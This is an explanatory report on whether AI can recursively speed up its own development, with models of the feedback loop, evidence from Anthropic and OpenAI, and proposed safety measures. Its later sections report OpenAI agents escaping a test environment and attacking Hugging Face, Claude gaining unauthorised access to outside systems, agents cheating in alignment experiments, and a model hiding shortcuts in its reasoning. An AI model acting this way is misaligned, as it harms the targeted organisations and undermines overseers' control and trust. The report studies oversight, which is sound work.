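The mathematician I. J. Good described the loop in 1965 (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. But further improvements are harder to find if earlier designers have already found the easy ones. Three papers from 2026 work out when the gains in design ability outweigh this added difficulty.

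### When acceleration sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures AI progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. By one measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The paper examines when this progress would speed up even if outside inputs, such as human labour or computing power, did not grow. It calls this self-sustaining acceleration.

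Each discovery changes how hard the next one is, and it also leads to more capable AI, which helps researchers. In industries from farming to semiconductors, ideas have become harder to find, so steady progress has taken more and more research. AI has to help researchers enough to offset this growing difficulty.

Cunningham and colleagues express each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 percent change in another. Acceleration sustains itself if

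d + a × c > 1

where d is the direct effect of past progress on the rate of discovery, c is the effect of efficiency on AI's capability, and a is the effect of capability on the rate of discovery. The strength of the loop through AI is the product a × c because each step passes on only what the one before it delivers.

Suppose d is 0.3, c is 2 and a is 0.3. The total is 0.3 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.9, so AI keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year unless outside inputs grow. If a rises to 0.4, the total is 1.1 and AI improves by a larger percentage each year. A total of exactly 1 would give exponential growth.

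### Putting numbers on the loop

To use real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors:

return to research × extra research per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of efficiency > 1

One estimate of the return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. At that return, research effort has to double every time efficiency doubles just to keep progress steady.

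The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining the results of many tests into one score. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, which means raising it by about 15 percent per point. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The actual figure seems to be lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so the 4.5 points from doubling efficiency make research about 1.5 times as productive, rather than twice as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely too high, because people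 tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and writing code is only part of research.

The result is also sensitive to how fast efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues assume it triples each year but also cite an estimate of tenfold growth. The table multiplies the three factors under both assumptions, with research effort still tripling each year.

| Rise in research productivity over 16 points | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises tenfold each year |
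|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Fourfold | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Eightfold | 0.8 | 1.8 |

If productivity rose fourfold and efficiency grew tenfold, the loop would already be above the threshold. Faster growth in research effort would lower the figures again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so total research effort may now be more than tripling each year.

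An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each point added about 6 percent at first and about 19 percent later, and the later figure is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think AI's contribution per point is rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

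Even then, it might not last. Suppose a training run takes 100 hours, half of them in a step that AI is good at improving. Making that step ten times faster cuts the run to 55 hours, but no further improvement to it can bring the total below 50. Progress would come in a spurt and then stall until AI learned to improve the rest of the run. Some new methods also help only in very large training runs, so better ideas may achieve little without more chips. But the calculation leaves out the revenue and investment that better AI attracts, which pay for more chips.

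The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become much better at improving training programs, and perhaps at coding and mathematics, but get better only slowly at work whose results are hard to check.

### A reproduction number for improvements

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks of an improvement what epidemiologists ask of an infection, whether it leads to more than one other. The reproduction number is

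R = χa / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that remains after testing, training and release, and σ is how much harder the gain makes the next gain.

Suppose a company's new model could make research 30 percent more productive, but slow reviews and failed experiments waste half of that benefit, leaving 15 percent. If the next improvement is 20 percent harder to find, R is 15/20, or 0.75. When research is fast compared with the development cycle, each cycle multiplies an extra gain by about R, so a gain of 1 leads to 0.75, then 0.56, and fades. If the company wastes only a quarter of the benefit, R is 22.5/20, or about 1.1, and the gain grows. A company can therefore raise R above 1 by improving its procedures, even if its AI becomes no more capable.

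Fast progress doesn't show that R is above 1. If a company doubles its staff and computing power, AI's help grows twice as fast, but so does the difficulty of further research, so R stays the same. A company can also have an R just above 1 and progress slowly, since small gains take time to build up.

Burtsev simulates how long AI would take to reach broad competence and then a much higher level of ability. The highest values of R in the table follow from his formula.

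| Strength of AI's help (a) | Highest R | Years to broad competence | Years to the higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21 | 74 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 13 | 25 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8 | 11 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5 |

Burtsev chose most of the values for illustration, so the years are not forecasts. But the second row shows that AI's help can save 22 years even when R is far below 1. In every scenario, R eventually falls below 1 as improvements become harder to find, though a new approach to AI could raise it again.

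Several laboratories can jointly exceed the threshold even if none does so alone. Suppose a gain of 1 at one laboratory leads to a further gain of 0.7 there and, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs, 0.4 at its only rival. If both laboratories start with a gain of 1, each has 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 in the next round. If they passed on half as much to each other, each would have 0.9. Someone who measured either laboratory by itself would find only the 0.7 and miss the combined effect.

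### Why growth to infinity needs ever shorter rounds

Economists' models often predict that a strong enough loop would produce hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity on a fixed date. Ord shows that this requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough.

He takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. On the faster computers they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since

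2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

Now suppose that making new chips takes at least three months, however fast the researchers think. The first four doublings finish after 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 years, and later ones follow every three months. Computers are 32 times as fast as at the start after four years and 8,192 times as fast after six. Growth is still very fast, but it is now exponential, so the speed never becomes infinite.

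Generation times that shrink too slowly have a similar effect. If the nth doubling took 2/n years (2, 1, ⅔, ½ and so on), the first hundred would take about ten years, and only finitely many would have finished by any given date. In Solomonoff's version, where each round takes half as long as the last, growth would still reach infinity after four years even if each round added a fixed amount of speed instead of doubling it.

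Ord doubts that the whole loop can become that short. AI can take just seconds to rewrite the software that guides it, but that software is only a small part of what makes it capable. Training a better model takes months, and developing a new generation of chipmaking machines takes decades. He considers it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over more of the research, settle into a faster exponential once each round of the loop could get no shorter, and then level off.

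This also limits what a measurement of loop strength can show. A total above 1 in Cunningham and colleagues' condition is evidence that an explosion has begun, but it covers only a short part of the process, and the total may change later. The measured rate of improvement also depends on the scale. Chess programs improve steadily on the standard rating system, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

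Progress can be dangerous even if it doesn't keep accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, people would still have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

We also can't tell from the strength of the loop whether faster research is good for people. A loop above the threshold might mostly make chatbots cheaper to run, while a weaker one could still lead to a cure for a disease or help someone build a weapon.

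### The speed-up at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of a speed-up comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how they analysed the test scores, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models.

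Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The exact figure matters because Anthropic has set a formal threshold at AI doubling the earlier pace of progress. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the company told the public in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. By early November, Anthropic had told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

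The introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, could also explain the faster pace. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, finds that three of four measures of AI's abilities began rising faster when companies introduced these models. A pseudonymous blogger points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread dating from 2024, that this earlier acceleration came mainly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's rate of progress doubled only in late 2025, so the company may have gained later from the same change in training. METR also thinks that other causes contributed more than AI's help in late 2025. The case for AI's help is stronger for 2026, but it depends heavily on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

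### OpenAI's faster drop in prediction errors

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 models that OpenAI had tested on its own unpublished code. Their loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

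This doesn't necessarily mean that AI made research seven times as fast. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. That would produce the same sudden drop without any help from AI.

Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Conversely, two capability indexes showed no break in trend to match the sudden fall in loss, according to Techkoll's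 *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers.

### How far AI can automate research

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind write in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that AI has only just begun to automate AI research. They find it plausible that AI already helps to build its successors by selecting or creating better training data. They add that obstacles usually slow this kind of growth eventually, but that nobody knows when that will happen here.

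At first, AI might help research without speeding it up. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI may have to contribute a great deal just to keep progress steady.

Tests suggest that AI can improve training methods to a limited extent. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), AI models proposed changes to a training program, and the researchers ran each proposal to test whether it helped. Within ten rounds, this search cut the time needed to train a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. But the models often stopped producing useful ideas early, and training them to propose better ones made them converge on simple changes.

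AI companies' own tests give mixed results too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but usually fail at complex debugging.

Models seem particularly weak at judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The blog post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also lists a lack of creativity and judgement among agents' current limitations. It adds that even if agents overcome these, limited computing power or the need for data from real-world experiments could still slow progress.

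### Why these results can all be right

A large speed-up in one part of research can have a small effect on the whole. Suppose writing code takes 30 percent of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. A project that took 100 days would then take 73, so the project would go about 1.4 times as fast. If the project was waiting for chips to run its experiments, it may not finish any sooner. AI could therefore write most of a company's code without speeding up its research much.

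AI can also improve quickly with little help from AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold, spending on chips grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11 each year. If spending grew fourfold instead, effective computing power would grow 18-fold, and models would probably improve faster even if AI did none of the research.

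The size of a speed-up also doesn't measure the strength of the loop. Suppose a company's AI has doubled the pace of research, but a more capable model would add nothing because every project is now waiting for chips. That part of the loop has a strength of zero. Another company might have gained only 20 percent so far but be gaining more from each new model. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns how fast AI is improving, while the three models require an estimate of how much each improvement adds to the next.

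### The data companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for figures that would fill most of these gaps. The table lists their main requests.

| What companies could publish | What it would help to measure | What is available now |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train each model since 2024, including the later stages | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Uncertain outside estimates |
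| Research staff by role and seniority | Growth in human effort | Mostly total staff numbers |
| Spending on experiments, by area and year | Whether a lack of computing power holds research back | Estimates for a few companies |
| Spending on running AI to do research | How much of the work AI does | Almost nothing |
| Total research spending, with an index of prices | Growth in overall research effort | Some estimates, but no series over time |
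| Randomised trials that give some researchers more capable AI | Extra research per unit of capability | Mostly surveys of staff |
| AI's results on real training problems, and its share of technical advances | Which parts of research AI can take over | Tests that differ from real research |
| Revenue, spending on data and the cost of raising money | How strongly better AI pays for further growth | Occasional revenue figures |

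They also suggest a cheap survey that asks research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If managers expected little speedup from doubling the researchers alone, adding many AI researchers might not help much either.

Ord would add the length of each round of development, especially for the main stages of training. Burtsev's model also requires the share of AI's contributions that reaches the next model and how much companies benefit from each other's discoveries.

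Companies have a reason to keep such figures private. Anthropic told METR that it had removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who acknowledged that publishing the loss data would show competitors where the company stood but thought shared safety standards were more urgent. In Burtsev's terms, publishing a new training method would strengthen the loop between companies. Yearly totals for staff and spending would give rivals much less to copy.

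## Can the features that mattered in history be checked in AI research?

People could measure most of the seven features in AI research, but AI companies hold much of the data. Anyone can check whether a company could take back a model it has released. Outsiders mostly can't find out how many safety incidents a company has had or how long it took to notice them. There is no agreed way to measure whether AI development will continue to depend on the people it affects.

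### What outsiders can learn or stop

People can't object to harm they never hear about, so the share of incidents a company discloses is a simple measure of feedback about harm. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models that should have stayed in a test environment reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The state claims the company disclosed only 28 of these incidents, or about a third, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes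 and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026).

California is suing OpenAI under general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that the state wants a court order and penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as a violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000. If it counted each of the roughly 700 agents in the July attack, OpenAI would owe $1.75 million for that attack alone. Neither sum would matter much to a company of OpenAI's size, but a court order requiring safeguards could. These are allegations, and the case has just begun.

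Laws written for AI mostly help officials learn about incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to the think tank Brookings. The law also lets members of the public report incidents and requires companies to send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally (text reproduced by the law firm Sidley). But incident reports are exempt from public records requests, according to another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Someone whose data an AI agent stole may therefore never see the report, although officials may share it with the legislature and other agencies.

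New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours and creates an office that can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). IRMI, an insurance publisher, says the public can report incidents there too but cannot sue under the act. Legislators dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections from the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a developer with $500 million, the smallest that counts as large under the act.

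An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. None of these reporting and audit rules lets an outsider halt a training run. The people harmed depend on officials to act for them, much as British mill children depended on factory inspectors.

### Checks on alignment research

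AI can already do useful safety research where a computer can score the results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to reduce ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and invented facts, in small open models. Five agents worked on each fault. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour, check the scores and try again. A separate program scored the results and disqualified any method that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

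For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents never saw. This depended on the agents working towards several different tests, because when they worked towards only one, the improvement did not carry over to others.

The agents also did better than people. Researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of about six hours of searching. But the comparison was uneven, because the agents' result is the highest of roughly 150 scores, and choosing the highest favours lucky results, while the people could not revise their ideas.

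In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 corrected an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours, the corrected version scored 65 percent on a safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. So a weaker model can improve a stronger one's behaviour, at least on faults that people know how to test for.

Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A test also has to exist before an agent can use it. Some faults may appear only over days of work, which makes each experiment slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that safety may improve more slowly than capability,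 where feedback is easier to get.

Models are much worse at judging whether safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked them to pick the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. If a line of research depends on getting five such choices right in a row, it would succeed about 27 percent of the time with 77 percent accuracy and about 8 percent of the time with 60 percent accuracy.

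Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so the rerun does not show that models are getting worse at judging research. It does suggest that this skill has not kept up with their skill at mathematics and coding.

Companies can also ask outside organisations to check their work. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators such as METR lasting access similar to an employee's. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) responds that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The objection about authority is the strongest, because an evaluator with plenty of access can find a problem without being able to make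 the company fix it, whereas Lean rejects a faulty proof whether or not its author agrees.

OpenAI wants developers to have structured safety documents before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as something OpenAI is still working towards. The structured documents would move the check earlier, to before a run continues, but it would be an outside check only if someone independent could reject them.

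### Seeing harm early

Many AI models reason in writing before they answer, and people can read this reasoning to look for bad behaviour. It is one of the best early warnings available, but training can make it less reliable. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for taking shortcuts in its written reasoning. The shortcuts it discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who counted only the open shortcuts would have missed this increase.

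Google may not be the only company that exposed its models' reasoning to grading during training. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the same practice among Anthropic's disclosures.

Outside reviewers have trouble judging what they would have missed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Its three reviewers, who work at METR, guessed that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not sure its methods would detect a higher risk. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although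 it removed nothing.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists some of the same limits. Models might hide abilities better, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, those tests would make it look safe. As with kuru, a lack of visible harm is reassuring only if harm would be visible by now.

A company can also cross its own warning threshold without realising it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the danger from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI speeding up research.

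The delay between an incident and its discovery would be a practical measure of early visibility. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a fourth case, from January, which the company found about seven months later, in August, while preparing records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Companies could publish this delay for every incident and say who noticed it first. METR has reported gaps in how AI companies monitor their own models.

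### How much can change before anyone responds?

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tightened its controls. Its monitors later caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a central system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and that the output also stops if the system becomes unavailable. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the new monitoring requires about 20 percent extra computing.

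The thirty-five seconds cover only the last step, and in July nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop. Legal reporting deadlines are slower still. California's reporting period starts only when the company discovers the incident, and an attack that lasts two and a half days can end before even New York's 72-hour deadline.

Those deadlines look much better when compared with the AI research loop as a whole. The table shows how much algorithmic efficiency would grow in the time each of several responses takes, at the two yearly growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues considered.

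| Response | Time taken | Growth if efficiency triples each year | Growth if it rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI halts a research model | 35 seconds | almost none | almost none |
| A developer reports an incident in New York | 72 hours | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| A developer reports an incident in California | 15 days | 4.6% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic finds the January incident | about 7 months | 90% | 280% |
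| California proposes SB 53 and puts it into force | about a year | 200% | 900% |

So a report that arrives after 15 days may be too late to stop an attack but early enough to influence how a company trains its next model. Slow discovery and slow lawmaking leave much less time. If AI speeds up research further, every figure except the first will get worse.

A company that pauses alone may lose ground to competitors, as either of the two armed states would if it disarmed alone. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that all leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going beyond each limit, and the limits would rise as people became more confident in AI safety. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first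 check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass.

OpenAI suggested using perplexity, along with other tests, to judge when a model reaches a limit. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's perplexity figures and offered to cooperate, but raised several objections. He thinks that because perplexity doesn't account for reinforcement learning, a limit based on it would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. He also thinks the measure is easy to manipulate. A company could exclude text similar to the test's from its training data, which would make the model look weaker without making it much less capable.

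The objections are to the measure used to set shared limits, not to the limits themselves. The families who gave up foot-binding together could easily see whether a neighbour had kept the promise. AI companies would need a measure that their rivals can check and that a company can't easily lower without making its model less capable.

### Shared models and shared mistakes

Debt connects AI companies financially, but shared models, tools and methods can also spread a technical mistake. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error by the partner had connected it to the real internet. The error affected several tests over several months.

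Using AI to check AI can create another kind of coupling. METR has told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). Suppose one model misses 10 percent of dangerous actions and a second, checking the same actions, also misses 10 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 1 percent. But if the second misses half of whatever the first misses, both miss 5 percent. Two copies of the same model might make nearly all the same mistakes, so adding the second would help little.

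Researchers can measure this overlap in public models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On questions with three wrong answers to choose from, unrelated mistakes would match about a third of the time. Outsiders can't run this comparison on the unreleased models that companies use to check each other's work.

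The study of automated safety researchers contains both kinds of overlap. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts and later reviewed suspected cheating. The agents also tended to settle on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. If a method this common had a hidden flaw, many later models could share it.

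Some traits can even spread between models through data that seems unrelated to them. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model favour owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model chose owls about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the training. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models. A company that trains many systems from one base model may therefore have trouble stopping a fault in one from spreading to the others. Companies know which of their models were used to train or check others, but they seldom publish a full list.

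### Taking a model back

Reversibility is the easiest feature to check from outside, because anyone can see whether people can download a model or only use it on the developer's servers. OpenAI could withdraw an update that made GPT-4o more flattering within days because it controlled the servers. Meta lost that option in 2023, after it shared the weights of its LLaMA model (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) with selected researchers and somebody posted them publicly about a week later. Meta could ask websites to remove the files but could not delete the copies on people's computers.

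Users can make a model harder to withdraw, even if it stays on the company's servers. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people complained that they had lost a companion or a tool they relied on, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. OpenAI could still have switched the model off, but doing so had become harder. Counting the people and businesses that could not easily replace a model would help to measure this difficulty, but only the developer has most of those figures.

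Withdrawing one model may not remove its abilities for long. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best downloadable models trailed the best models overall by about three months. With that gap, even if a company withdrew a dangerous model, someone else could release the weights of a similar one about three months after the original came out. Switching off a model also doesn't recover stolen data or stop rivals from using a training method it discovered.

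Released weights also have benefits. Outside researchers can examine them, as in the study of automated safety researchers, and no company can suddenly cut off the people who use them. The difficulty of undoing a release therefore matters most when nobody yet knows whether the model will do good or harm.

### Will AI development keep needing people?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of this work more cheaply, people would lose that leverage even if no AI system tried to seize power. The losses could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation could press for laws that encourage more of it, while people with shrinking incomes would have less influence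 to resist. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human control, and possibly extinction.

Oil states offer a rough test of whether people keep political power when their government needs less tax from them, since oil revenue can replace some of it. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ten years later Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing oil wealth did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and remained one. This evidence suggests that people can keep political power after a government stops needing their money, but oil states still need people to run offices, armies and police forces, and a state with capable enough AI might not.

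Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, questions whether people would let this happen. If their AI systems reliably served them, they could use those systems to notice the danger and defend their interests. He sees greater risks in AI systems not doing what people want, or in a few people controlling them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition can push everyone towards an outcome most of them can see coming, as it did with foot-binding.

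Another objection is that people can live well without work. Pensioners do, because they have savings, state pensions and votes. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners 40. If AI raises output to 300 while wages fall to 30, total income triples, but people who live only on wages lose half their income on average. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 10 percent whether or not the society taxes and shares the gains. The share is therefore useful as a warning that workers are losing leverage, but it is a poor measure of how well people live.

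In the United States, labour's share of income in the business sector outside farming fell to 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. But much of the decline came before modern chatbots, so AI cannot explain most of it.

Evidence on jobs is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in American payroll records that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs. Yale's Budget Lab looked at the whole workforce in October 2025 and found no clear disruption in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. Both findings can be right, because young people in the most exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. These figures predate the models of 2026, which can do far more.

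Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that parts of AI research are becoming automated but that people remain involved. Decrypt reported in October that about 88 percent of Google's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Other companies could publish the same measure, but it shows how much a company needs its engineers, and most people affected by AI do not work on it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking broader signs, such as how much of the economy runs on AI and how large a part it plays in making laws. There is no agreement on how to combine such figures or on how low human involvement could fall before people lost their leverage.

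### What people can measure now

The last column of the table separates what anyone can measure today from what companies could publish and what still has no agreed measure.

| Feature | Possible measure | Known in late 2026 | Who holds the data | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost feedback | Share of incidents disclosed, and what those affected can do about them | California says OpenAI disclosed 28 of at least 80; state laws mostly inform officials | Companies and state offices | Legal powers are public; full incident counts are mostly unpublished |
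| Outside check | Accuracy on new cases that nobody used in training | AI reduced ten testable faults but judged research proposals poorly | Researchers for public tests, companies for internal ones | Measurable now for known faults; no agreed measure for research judgement |
| Early visibility | Time from incident to discovery, and who noticed | One incident at Anthropic stayed hidden for about seven months | Companies | Measurable but mostly unpublished; no agreed measure for unknown harms |
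| Speed margin | Growth of the process before people can respond | OpenAI can halt a model in 35 seconds, but legal reports may take 15 days | Companies for detection times, governments for deadlines | Deadlines are public; most detection times are unpublished |
| Coupling | How often models make the same mistakes, and which models train or check others | Public models often share errors; one partner's tests led to four incidents | Researchers for public models, companies for internal ones | Measurable now for public models; unpublished for internal ones |
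| Reversibility | Whether copies exist outside the developer's control, and how many users could not switch | Companies can withdraw hosted models but not downloaded weights | Everyone for the type of release, companies for users' reliance | Type of release is measurable now; reliance is mostly unpublished |
| Dependence on people | Labour's share of income, jobs, and human involvement in decisions | Young workers in exposed jobs lost ground by 2025; Google's code mostly still needs people | Statistical agencies, payroll firms and AI companies | Parts are measurable now; no agreed overall measure |
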